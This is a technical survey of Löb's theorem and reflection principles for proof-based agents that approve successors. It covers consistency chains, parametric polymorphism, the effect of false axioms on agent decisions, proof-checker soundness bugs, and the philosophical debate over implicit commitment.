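Limiting the agents' proof searches doesn't help in Herreshoff's waterfall. To justify waiting, the agent on day n needs only a fixed argument plus a check of the number n. A modest limit that grows with n leaves room for that proof, so the agents still wait forever. With such a limit, a finite calculation determines what each agent does, so "some agent presses the button" is a false Σ1 sentence. The theories in the waterfall are therefore not even 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh note that Visser's theories aren't 1-consistent either.

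Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with a single agent that can leave its code unchanged and face the same choice again tomorrow. They think the problem extends beyond formal proofs, because the informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough. A system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle has almost the same problem.

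They also point out an advantage of the obstacle. An agent that uses ZFC for itself and its successor cannot prove that its later self will press the button, so it presses the button now. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### A sound chain for goals of the form "never"

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found a chain of sound theories by asking each one to prove less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines T_n as PA plus the single axiom

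ψ(n) → Con(T_(n+1)).

As before, PA proves ψ(n) for each particular n, so T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)). The consistency proof is also nearly the same as in Visser's case. If ZFC were inconsistent and n were the smallest code of a contradiction, T_n would be PA, T_(n−1) would be PA+1, and T_0 would be PA+n. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

This time soundness also follows, because the only axiom T_n adds to PA is the statement that T_(n+1) is consistent, and that statement is true. This argument fails for a waterfall, because a theory can be consistent without its reflection axioms being true.

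The designer doesn't have to trust ZFC. Fallenstein shows that if ψ(n) instead means that n does not code a contradiction in T_0, it is enough that every theory PA+n is consistent.

Con(T_(n+1)) is equivalent to reflection for Π1 sentences, so the parent can use the five-step argument whenever its goal is Π1. "The world is never destroyed" is Π1 if a finite calculation can settle whether the world has been destroyed by a given time. The agent in T_n can approve a successor in T_(n+1), which can approve one in T_(n+2), without end. "Someone eventually presses the button" is not Π1, because no finite number of days without a press refutes it. But the agents still avoid the paradox because their theories are sound. If an agent waits because it has proved that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent will press it.

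The loss of strength along this chain is small. Each parent can prove that its successor's theory is consistent, which the successor itself cannot prove. But every T_n is PA plus one true Π1 axiom, so they all prove the same functions total as PA. In the last section's chains, which used uniform reflection, each successor could prove fewer functions total than its parent.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise utility, if later rewards count for less. Suppose that at each time t, action a gives an expected utility u_t(a) between 0 and 1, with a weight γ_t, and that the weights have a finite sum. To choose a over a default action d, the agent must prove that the weighted total for a is at least the total for d. This compares two infinite sums, but it is equivalent to the claim that, for all M and N,

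Σ_(t≤M) γ_t u_t(a) + Σ_(t>M) γ_t ≥ Σ_(t≤N) γ_t u_t(d).

The left side is the most that a could still yield, given its first M steps. The right side is what d yields in its first N steps alone. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights are rational and computable, each case is a finite calculation, and the whole claim is Π1.

Discounting also removes the paradox. If the reward for pressing the button shrinks with each day of delay, "waiting forever is at least as good as pressing now" is a false Π1 sentence, which a consistent theory containing PA cannot prove. But the designer then has to give the agent a goal in which the distant future counts for almost nothing.

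### How much reliability an endless chain can pass on

Logicians had already found endless sequences of theories T_n in which each theory proves the next consistent. Haim Gaifman asked whether any such sequence could be computable. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with showing that there is a computable one made up of sound extensions of PA, but that if the theories in such a sequence are consistent, PA cannot prove "for every n, T_n proves Con(T_(n+1))".

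The second part follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA could prove that sentence, and let I be "every T_n is inconsistent". If PA proves I, then so does every T_n, since they all extend PA. Each T_n then proves that T_(n+1) is both consistent and inconsistent, so each T_n is inconsistent. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □I → I. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I, so T_0 proves that T_1 is inconsistent. Since T_0 also proves Con(T_1), T_0 is inconsistent.

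Each agent can approve its successor, but proving that every later agent will be able to do the same requires assumptions beyond PA. A designer who accepts the consistency of ZFC can prove this for Fallenstein and Christiano's chain.

Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh showed that there is a computably enumerable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the 1-consistency of the next, but that no such sequence exists for 2-consistency. The button problem gives a quick proof of the negative result, because the agents used only reflection for Σ2 sentences, which is what 2-consistency amounts to.

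| What each theory proves about the next | Is there a computable endless chain of theories that are reliable to this degree? | Example of a goal that needs this much |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Yes, and the theories can be sound | The lamp never breaks. |
| 1-consistency | Yes | Every request eventually gets an answer. |
| 2-consistency | No | From some day on, the lamp stays lit. |
| Full uniform reflection | No; the theories can be consistent, but each proves a false sentence | Any goal that arithmetic can express |

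The examples assume that a finite calculation can settle what happens on any given day. This holds if the agents have limited search time, and then even the button is safe in a chain based on 1-consistency. "Some agent presses the button" is now a Σ1 sentence. T_0 proves it by the usual argument, and since T_0 is 1-consistent, it is true. So some agent must reach its time limit before finding a proof that lets it wait, and it then presses the button. For every time limit that PA can prove always ends, the proofs along such a chain must eventually become too long to find in time.

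This method doesn't work for some goals. Suppose the agents may experiment with the lamp for as long as they need but must eventually leave it lit for good, which is a Σ2 goal. A parent can still approve a particular successor if it has proofs about that successor's actions. But in any computable endless chain in which each agent relies on 2-consistency to approve the next, the agents' theories prove Σ2 sentences that are false. The designer can avoid this by setting a deadline, which turns the goal into the Π1 sentence "the lamp is lit on every day after day 100".

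The theories in the positive cases are also artificial. Walsh notes that all known infinite descents in consistency strength come from self-reference and other tricks devised for the purpose. The theories mathematicians use in practice seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength, but nobody can prove this without a precise definition of "natural theory", which doesn't yet exist. Walsh reports that even artificial descents are impossible for a stronger kind of soundness, which requires a theory's provable Π¹₁ sentences (those that begin with "for every set of numbers") to be true. In any infinite sequence of theories that are sound in this sense and extend a standard theory of numbers and sets, at least one theory fails to prove that the next is sound in this sense, whether or not the sequence is computable.

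### Chains that no computer can list

Antonio Montalbán and Vladimir Shavrukov independently asked whether 2-consistency would allow an endless chain if the sequence did not have to be computable. They had in mind sequences that a program could compute if it could look up whether other programs halt. In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh showed that the answer depends on how a formula of arithmetic describes the sequence.

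The formula can pick out the axioms of each theory, so that τ(n, k) means "k is an axiom of T_n", or it can pick out a program, so that τ(n, k) means "k is the program that lists the axioms of T_n". For computable sequences the choice makes no difference, because every theory involved can prove what the nth entry is. For other sequences, a theory may be unable to prove which axioms or which program the formula picks out.

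| The formula picks out | A 2-consistent chain exists with a | No such chain exists with a |
|---|---|---|
| the axioms of each theory | Π1 formula | Σ1 formula |
| a program for each theory | Π2 formula | Σ2 formula |

For m-consistency with m ≥ 2, the general pattern is Π(m−1) against Σ(m−1) in the first row and Πm against Σm in the second. In every case, each theory must also prove that the formula picks out a next entry in the sequence. A program with a halting oracle can decide Π1 formulas, and any sequence it computes has a Σ2 description. So the answer to Montalbán and Shavrukov's first question is yes if the formula lists axioms and no if it names programs.

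The positive results adapt Visser's construction. Visser's T_n depends on whether any number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which a computer can check. Łełyk and Walsh instead ask whether every Σm sentence with a proof coded by a number up to n in a certain strong theory is *true*. When m is 2 or more, no computer can check this in general, so their sequence is not computable.

The second row of the table is the relevant one because a parent has to write its successor's code. In that row, T_n proves "whatever program τ picks out next, its theory is 2-consistent", but this doesn't settle whether τ picks out the program the parent has just written. A parent would want T_n to prove directly that the particular next program's theory is 2-consistent, and Łełyk and Walsh also consider chains of this kind. If each theory also proves that τ picks out a next program, no Σ2 formula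 describes such a chain.

### One theory with a counter

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. The theory adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. Call the theory K. For every formula φ it has the axiom

κ > 0 → ∀x (□_K φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ−1)).

In words, if K proves something about κ, then it holds for the number before κ.

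All the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they hold trivially. If they are all true when κ is 5, then everything K proves is true when κ is 5. This is what the axioms state when κ is 6, so they are true then too. With ⊥ as φ, K proves "if κ > 0, then K is consistent". This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem because K cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

An agent that uses K takes an action if it can prove that the world will then stay safe for κ steps. When it considers a successor with the same rule, it knows that whatever the successor does, the successor will have a proof in K that the world stays safe for κ steps. From this, the parent can infer only that the world stays safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover. But the handover takes one step, which the parent can check directly, so the total is κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore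 approve an exact copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. The first agent's conclusion is true for every value of κ, so the world stays safe forever.

This works only for goals that a designer can split into separate requirements for each time step. "Press the button by day 100" is such a goal, but "press it someday" is not.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a related technique, model polymorphism, in the theorem prover HOL4. HOL stands for higher-order logic. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself, including the part of its code that approves replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) mean roughly that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, one above another. These are infinite sizes so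 large that one cannot reach them from smaller sets by taking unions or sets of all subsets. The system installs version v only if it receives a proof of

for all t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

HOL4 then derives a reflection principle: if that sentence is provable, then for all t, L(t+1) → Safe(t, v). The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the proof did. But to be safe for t + 1 updates, the current system only needs its replacement to be safe for t updates. The extra cardinal and the used-up update therefore cancel out, and each new version can keep the same rule.

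The user still has to assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, but one that set theorists often study. They automated the proofs of the reflection principle but left building a self-replacing system to future work.

One proposal tried to let κ be an ordinal, so that an agent could prove that κ is at least ω instead of treating it as some finite number. Its author withdrew it after finding a mistake in the proof. The argument replaces κ with κ − 1 at each step, but a limit ordinal such as ω has no predecessor, and the theory could not prove that κ was a successor ordinal.

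### Changing what counts as trust

The remaining proposals weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* examines standard logics of knowledge and belief. In KD45, the most common logic of belief, agents believe every theorem, believe what follows from their beliefs, and, when they believe something, believe that they believe it. With self-referring sentences added, these rules are enough to prove Löb's theorem for belief. KD45 also has the axiom "the agent does not believe a contradiction". The agent believes this axiom, so by Löb's theorem it also believes a contradiction, which makes the logic inconsistent.

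The standard logics of knowledge fail in a similar way. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues against saving them by excluding self-referring sentences, because game theorists already use such sentences to define common knowledge. It instead proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem for belief and knowledge, but not for provability in PA.

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* keeps PA's provability predicate and adds a second predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Every sentence implies that it is assertible, but the converse is not an axiom. Sentences that contain the new predicate follow intuitionistic logic. The system proves that all its theorems are assertible and that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't violate Gödel's theorem, because the system cannot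 infer from this that it is consistent.

Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. A designer can therefore let an agent act on a proof that safe(b) is assertible. This helps when the agent has proved only "either safe(b) is true or it is provable", because each alternative implies that safe(b) is assertible.

With this rule, a parent can approve a successor that acts only on ordinary proofs of safe(b), because whatever the successor proves is assertible. If the successor follows the parent's more permissive rule, the parent can conclude only that it is assertible that safe(b) is assertible. The designer can allow the parent to act on two layers of assertibility, but if the successor may also act on two, the parent needs three.

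## What a false or inconsistent axiom does to decisions

The gains in the earlier sections depend on the added axioms being true. A designer can get this wrong in three ways. The theory may be inconsistent, in which case it proves every sentence. It may be consistent but false, like PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves that PA is inconsistent. Or the designer may add consistency or reflection axioms along a code that doesn't stand for an ordinal.

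A fake code is dangerous because each new axiom looks as harmless as the one before. The resulting theory may still be inconsistent, as in Turing's construction, or consistent but false, like the waterfalls.

Occasionally a fake code does no harm. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) proved that theories can be arranged along some orderings with infinite descents so that each theory includes the true statement that all theorems of the lower theories are true. The proof is indirect and doesn't construct such an ordering. By the argument about the button, no computer could list an infinite descent in such an ordering. Alexander also showed that this arrangement is impossible if the theories include some basic facts about computable ordinals, so a designer can't count on a fake code being harmless.

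### A bet on inconsistency

Suppose action 1 pays 10 if PA is inconsistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always pays 5. Action 2 is the right choice. The table shows what modal UDT does with three theories, with payoffs in brackets.

| Rank | PA agent takes | PA+1 agent takes | PA + ¬Con(PA) agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (10) | 1 (10) | 1 (10) |
| 1 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| 2 and above | 2 (5) | 2 (5) | 1 (0) |

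The PA agent acts on "1 leads to 10" at ranks 0 and 1. That sentence is false at rank 1, so from rank 2 on the agent has no proof of it and takes action 2. The PA+1 agent does the same. The PA agent can't prove that PA is consistent, but this doesn't worsen its decision here, because it would take the bet only if it could prove that PA is *inconsistent*.

¬Con(PA) deletes every row except the one for rank 0, which is the row Con(PA) deletes. PA + ¬Con(PA) therefore proves a letterless formula exactly when the formula is true at rank 0. "1 leads to 10" is true at rank 0, so the agent takes action 1 at every rank and gets 0.

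An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent that uses one stops at the first sentence on its list. That sentence is "1 leads to 10", so the agent takes the bet and gets 0, as the PA + ¬Con(PA) agent does. If the designer had numbered the safe action first, the agent with the inconsistent theory would have taken it by luck, but the PA + ¬Con(PA) agent would still have taken the bet.

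A theory built along a fake code contains Con(PA), so an agent that uses it turns the bet down if the theory is consistent. The agent makes its mistakes in other problems, such as waiting forever for someone else to press the button.

### Ordinary choices

The false axiom can also ruin decisions that have nothing to do with consistency. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 pay 5, 0 and 10, whatever PA proves.

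| Agent's theory | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| PA | 3 | 10 |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | 2 | 0 |
| any inconsistent theory | 1 | 5 |

PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that every theory containing PA is inconsistent, including PA + ¬Con(PA) itself. So it proves that the agent's search will succeed immediately and that the agent will take action 1 and not action 2. This makes "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 10" a theorem. In reality, the search for a proof of "1 leads to 10" fails, because the theory is consistent and proves that action 1 yields 5. The agent then finds a proof of the next sentence on its list, "2 leads to 10", and takes action 2.

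The PA agent avoids this trap because it acts on "2 leads to 10" only at rank 1. It gets 0 there, which makes the sentence unprovable from rank 2 on.

The same reasoning applies to any problem with at least two actions. If the PA + ¬Con(PA) agent can't prove that action 1 leads to the best outcome, it can prove that action 2 does, because its theory implies that it won't take action 2. So it never takes any action after the second on its list, however good the later ones are. In this example it does worse than an agent whose theory is inconsistent.

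### A FairBot that others can exploit

Barasz and colleagues note that FairBot's protection against defectors depends on whether we can trust its formal system. Suppose FairBot searches the proofs of PA + ¬Con(PA), and its opponent cooperates if PA is inconsistent and defects otherwise. PA is consistent, so the opponent defects. But FairBot's theory proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that the opponent cooperates. FairBot cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent gets 3. A FairBot that searches the proofs of PA doesn't find a proof that the opponent cooperates, so it defects and gets 1.

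The opponent doesn't need to read FairBot's code during the game. Its author only needs to know one false theorem of FairBot's theory, and can then write a player that cooperates exactly when that theorem is true. (If the players are real programs, the author needs a theorem whose truth the program can check.)

Testing this FairBot against DefectBot wouldn't reveal the problem. The theory is consistent, so it doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot correctly defects. The test would expose an inconsistent theory, because FairBot would then cooperate with everyone.

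The false axiom is harmless in other matches. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA + ¬Con(PA) still cooperates with one using PA+1, although the two theories contradict each other. Both theories contain PA, which is enough to prove by Löb's theorem that the two cooperate, so neither player needs its extra axiom. Modal UDT is more vulnerable than FairBot, which searches for a proof of only one sentence. Modal UDT checks a list of sentences, and a false one can come before the true one.

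### How the errors come to light

If a designer adds Con(S) as an axiom and S is inconsistent, the agent's theory becomes inconsistent too, since PA can verify the contradiction in S. A computer that lists the proofs of S will eventually find that contradiction, though the search might take longer than anyone could wait.

The program for such a search can be very small. In October 2026, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reported a Turing machine, the simplest standard model of a computer, with 230 internal states that halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. The machine works with a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. A November post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a 192-state machine for New Foundations, a set theory that Quine proposed in 1937. A contributor found this smaller machine with an OpenAI model. If ZFC is consistent, the 230-state machine will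 run forever, but running it for any length of time can't prove that it will.

No finite test can refute a false claim that a proof exists. Suppose an agent that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) checks every PA proof of up to a trillion symbols and finds no contradiction. Its theory already proves that no contradiction is that short, so the agent concludes that the contradiction must be longer. It can draw the same conclusion after every later search.

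The agent may also learn nothing from losing the bet. A real machine that pays out if PA is inconsistent can pay only after it finds a contradiction, so while the machine is still searching, the agent expects to be paid later.

Whether a finite search can expose a fake code depends on what is wrong with it. In Turing's construction, such a search finds the number that fails the test, which reveals the fault in the code. In other cases the fault is an infinite descent, and following the ordering down for any finite number of steps doesn't show whether the descent will stop.

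### Why the theory cannot check itself

If an agent searches its own theory for a proof that the theory is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it will find one only if the theory is inconsistent. The designer could use the diagonal lemma to write an axiom that means "the theory containing this axiom is consistent", but the theory would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent.

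A more useful test is to look for a proof, within the theory, that the theory itself is inconsistent. A theory with such a proof is either inconsistent or false, and the agent could then stop and alert its designer. This test catches PA + ¬Con(PA), but it misses PA with the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, this second theory is consistent and false, yet it doesn't prove its own inconsistency. If it did, PA would prove that the theory's consistency implies ZFC's. ZFC proves that the theory is consistent, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An agent using this theory also chooses correctly among the three actions above, so ordinary decisions might not reveal the mistake.

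Extending the language doesn't remove the difficulty. Alexander considers theories with a symbol for what they themselves prove. Under mild assumptions, such a theory is untrue if it includes both the statement that its theorems are true and a statement of which program lists them. Carlson proved that a true theory can include the statements that its theorems are true and that *some* program lists them, as long as it doesn't identify the program. An agent that can read its own source code knows which program lists its theorems, but it can't safely add that fact as an axiom.

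### What happens to successors

An inconsistent parent can prove that any successor is safe, so its approval is no evidence of safety. A parent that uses PA + ¬Con(PA) has the opposite problem, because it can't use the five-step argument to approve even a successor that reasons in plain PA. Its theory implies that every theory containing PA proves that every action is safe. To trust such a theory, the parent would have to prove that every action really is safe.

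Other false axioms pass easily from parent to successor. Let T be PA plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, then T stays consistent after any finite number of rounds of uniform reflection, by the same argument as for Visser's theories. Agents using this hierarchy of theories can therefore approve successors just as they would if T were true. Each successor's theory is weaker than its parent's but still contains the false axiom.

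A parent can also make a successor's sound theory unsound by passing on theorems it has proved, which it might do to limit the loss of strength. Any false theorems it passes on become axioms of the successor.

Kreisel's rule of climbing only on certified codes blocks Turing's trick as long as the theories are consistent, but it gives limited protection beyond that. A consistent theory can prove a false Π2 sentence and use it to prove that a defective ordering has no infinite descent. The next theory then starts from a fake code that passed the check.

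### Systems that experts trusted

Logicians have several times proposed axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

| System | Proposed | Refuted | By | Lasted about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's Basic Law V | 1893 | 1902 | Bertrand Russell | 9 years |
| Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, first edition | 1940 | 1942 | J. Barkley Rosser | 2 years |
| Reinhardt cardinals, with the axiom of choice | 1967 | 1971 | Kenneth Kunen | 4 years |
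| Martin-Löf's first type theory | 1971 | 1972 | Jean-Yves Girard | 1 year |

Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic. His Basic Law V gives every concept an extension, roughly the set of things that fall under it, and makes two extensions equal exactly when they have the same members. Russell wrote to him that the law allows a set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't. The second volume of Frege's work was already in press, and he added an appendix with a repair. Stanisław Leśniewski later showed that the repaired law also fails.

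Quine's book allowed too many collections to be members of others, and Rosser used this to derive a paradox about the ordering of all ordinals. Per Martin-Löf's theory had a type of all types that included itself, and Girard derived a related paradox from it. Logicians were suspicious of Quine's earlier system, New Foundations, for decades, but it has held up better. According to theHigherGeometer, a proof checked in Lean shows that it is no stronger than a much more conventional theory.

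Large cardinal axioms assert that very large infinite sets exist. Many do so through a map that preserves all statements and sends the universe of sets into a part of itself. The stronger the axiom, the more closely that part resembles the whole universe. According to *Kunen inconsistency*, the natural limit of this trend is a map from the universe to itself that moves at least one set. William Reinhardt suggested such a map, and the resulting Reinhardt cardinals were more of a proposal than an accepted axiom. Kunen's theorem that no such map exists was the first outright refutation of a large cardinal axiom. Others have since found different proofs, including the one in *A new proof of Kunen's inconsistency* (Zapletal, 1996).

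Kunen's proof uses the axiom of choice, and *Reinhardt Cardinals and Eventually Dominating Functions* (2025) describes the case without choice as still open. In January 2026, McCallum presented a proof in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt Cardinals with ZF* that Reinhardt cardinals are inconsistent even without choice. The argument would rule out almost all the large cardinal axioms that set theorists have studied as alternatives to choice. Some caution is reasonable, because McCallum withdrew an earlier paper on the same question, *The choiceless cardinals are inconsistent* (2017). An anonymous reviewer of a draft of the new paper also asked why the argument wouldn't refute a weaker axiom that many set theorists think is consistent. McCallum replied that one step needs the stronger assumption.

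All the errors in the table are inconsistencies. We can infer little from them about how often experts accept axioms that are consistent but false, because those axioms lead to no contradiction that anyone could have found.

### Errors in the proof checker

An agent also relies on the program that checks its proofs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

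De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, skipped a check on certain definitions. Nanoda, another proof checker, made that check but had an unrelated bug, and the false disproof exploited both bugs. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers produced a fix an hour later. The false disproof lasted three days, but the kernel bug was much older. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* lists all versions of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected.

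According to the release note from Lean (2026), a bug allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's axioms were not at fault, but for an agent the effect would be the same as that of an inconsistent theory. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, a verifier checks proofs from an untrusted suggester, so a suggester that exploited such a bug could get any action approved.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Paulson prefers to put less into the kernel. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few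 principles and derive the rest, so a mistake in a derived definition can't create a contradiction. He adds that Isabelle, the system he works on, has had soundness bugs too.

The developers have since verified a checker called con-leche. Anthropic's Claude wrote this kernel in Lean and proved it consistent under close human supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself, but the official kernel checked the proof, which also assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Compiler bugs could also still cause errors, so Lean includes a translation of con-leche into another programming language as a further check.

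### Spurious proofs in a sound theory

A valid proof from true axioms can also lead an agent to a bad decision. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) describes a problem in which action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent receives a proof from a separate program. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields a certain amount and that all others yield no more, the agent takes that action.

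The program searches for a proof of the sentence X: "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". If X has a proof, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1. Both halves of X are then true, the second only because the agent takes action 1. The theory can carry out this argument, so it proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X. The program finds the proof, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

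Vladimir Nesov commented that the program is dangerous because it accepts only a spurious argument and the agent then trusts the result. But the same thing can happen by accident. If the world runs a long computation before giving the 10, the natural proof that another action is better gets longer while the spurious proof stays about the same length, so an agent that tries short proofs first may find the spurious one.

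Adding true axioms wouldn't help, because Löb's theorem also applies to the stronger theory. The designer has to change how the agent searches. Modal UDT looks for proofs of the best outcome first, so in this example it gets the 10.

A designer can distinguish the two kinds of failure by comparing the payoff an agent proved it would get with the payoff it receives. The agent in cousin_it's example proves that action 1 yields 5 and gets 5, so the payoff doesn't reveal that the agent relied on a spurious proof. The PA + ¬Con(PA) agent with three actions proves that action 2 yields 10 but gets 0. When an agent receives less than it proved it would, an axiom or the checker is wrong.

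## What could justify the next axiom

Comparing payoffs exposes a bad axiom only after the agent has acted on it, so a designer who wants to avoid the damage needs a reason to believe the axiom before adding it. Gödel's second theorem rules out proving an axiom such as Con(PA) in the theory the agent already has. Many philosophers of mathematics therefore look for the reason in what the designer already believes. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, describes the intuition that someone who accepts a theory of sets also seems to accept that it is consistent.

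### From accepting a theory to trusting its proofs

Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis. It says that anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is thereby committed to further sentences in T's language that T does not prove. The usual argument that reflection is one of these commitments has four steps:

1. You accept T's axioms, so you accept that they are true.
2. T's rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true sentences.
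3. So every theorem of T is true.
4. So you should accept that if T proves φ, then φ.

To turn this into a proof when T is PA, we have to add a symbol True, with axioms that determine whether a compound sentence is true from the truth of its parts. For example, "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not true. These axioms are enough for step 2.

Step 3 implicitly uses induction on the length of proofs. We assume that every theorem with a proof of at most n lines is true, show the same for n + 1 lines, and conclude that all theorems are true. The property in this induction is stated using the symbol True. PA has an induction axiom for every property its own language can express, but that language cannot express truth, so PA lacks the axiom this argument needs.

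Suppose we add the truth axioms to PA, along with the assumption that all of PA's usual axioms are true. If we don't extend induction to the new truth predicate, the resulting theory proves no new sentences of arithmetic. Extending induction lets the theory prove that every theorem of PA is true.

There is a good case for extending induction to properties that involve truth. *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza 2018) cites Hartry Field's observation that induction rests on the fact that each number has only finitely many predecessors. Someone who accepts induction for this reason has no obvious ground for refusing the extension, but someone who accepts PA only as a particular list of axioms can refuse it.

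Brauer (2022) points out a different drawback in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*. Once a theory of truth proves reflection, the commitment is no longer implicit, and the designer has to justify the theory of truth instead. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, asks whether such arguments could give anyone better grounds for believing that T is consistent. Someone who suspects a contradiction in T already has a reason to doubt step 1. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds several arguments for the implicit commitment thesis unconvincing and suggests that a soundness proof explains why reflection is true rather than giving us a reason to believe it.

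The four steps also carry over any mistakes in T, so reflection for T is at best as secure as T. For example, someone who accepts PA + ¬Con(PA) would have to accept that this theory is consistent, even though it proves its own inconsistency.

### Could one accept a theory and stop there?

Dean objected that some coherent reasons for accepting a theory give no reason to go beyond it. He called a theory epistemically stable if it can be accepted for such a reason, and gave two examples. William Tait argued that finitist mathematics is exactly what primitive recursive arithmetic proves. Daniel Isaacson argued that PA captures the arithmetical truths we can perceive directly from our grasp of the natural numbers, while results such as Goodstein's theorem rely on hidden higher-order concepts.

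Reflection would commit both of them to more than they accept. Nicolai and Piazza note that uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA, yields all of PA. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to transfinite induction up to ε₀. They also discuss Edward Nelson, who doubted that exponentiation is defined for all numbers. Over a theory that meets Nelson's standards, uniform reflection for pure logic yields PA, which proves that exponentiation is always defined.

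Dean's objection is a bigger problem for the thesis than for an agent's designer. Isaacson doesn't deny Goodstein's theorem. A designer who shares his view can still add Con(PA) to the agent's axioms, as long as the designer has a reason that goes beyond understanding the natural numbers.

Nicolai and Piazza reply to Dean by arguing that everyone who accepts T must accept only a "semantic core", which consists of the truth axioms and the statement that T's axioms are true, without the extra induction. Any further commitments depend on why the person accepts T. For PA's usual axioms, the core proves no new arithmetical theorems, so it would not lead the agent to light the lamp.

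Łełyk and Nicolai show in *A theory of implicit commitment* that even this modest core depends on the choice of axioms for PA. One can also axiomatize PA as elementary arithmetic plus uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic. The theorems are the same, but the core for these axioms proves uniform reflection for PA and any finite number of further rounds of reflection.

They derive the full commitment from two principles:

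- **Invariance.** If a simple procedure turns every proof from T′ into a proof from T, then accepting T commits you to whatever accepting T′ would.
- **Axiomatic reflection.** If elementary arithmetic proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every number n, then accepting T commits you to "for all x, φ(x)".

Neither principle alone requires anyone to go beyond PA, but together they yield uniform reflection. For any particular numbers p and n, T proves "if p codes a T-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", because T decides whether p codes such a proof. Let T′ be elementary arithmetic with all these sentences as axioms. A simple procedure turns proofs from T′ into proofs from T, so by invariance, accepting T brings the commitments of T′. The definition of T′ makes it plain that there is such an axiom for every p and n, so by axiomatic reflection, these commitments include the general statement, which is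 uniform reflection for T.

This is the general statement that a parent agent needs about its successor's proofs. A person who accepts T can use the two principles to justify it. But a parent that adopted the principles as rules would be reasoning in a theory stronger than T, and the principles would apply again to that theory.

Łełyk and Nicolai conclude that no theory is epistemically stable, since anyone with a reason to accept a theory must be able to recognise its axioms. Tait's finitist may be an exception. Brauer argues that the finitist can accept each axiom of primitive recursive arithmetic but can't grasp the theory as a whole, because that requires a general concept of function. In that case, the thesis doesn't apply. In response to Isaacson, Brauer grants that reflection requires the concept of a proof as well as an understanding of numbers, but humans have that concept.

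### Certainty, entitlement and believability

Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead of truth, where a claim is certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Any reason to doubt a consequence of some axioms is also a reason to doubt the axioms. So if T's axioms are certain, there is no mathematically plausible scenario in which T proves φ and φ fails, which makes local reflection for T certain too. The same argument then applies to T with local reflection added. Therefore, no one can be certain that a given computable list of axioms captures exactly the certain part of mathematics, because the list's consistency would also be certain and the list wouldn't prove it.

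The argument doesn't carry over to beliefs that are merely well supported. Brauer shows that if it did, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. But Frege presumably had good reasons for Basic Law V, which made his theory inconsistent. So the argument doesn't help the designer with strong set theories that are plausible but not certain, where the risk is greatest.

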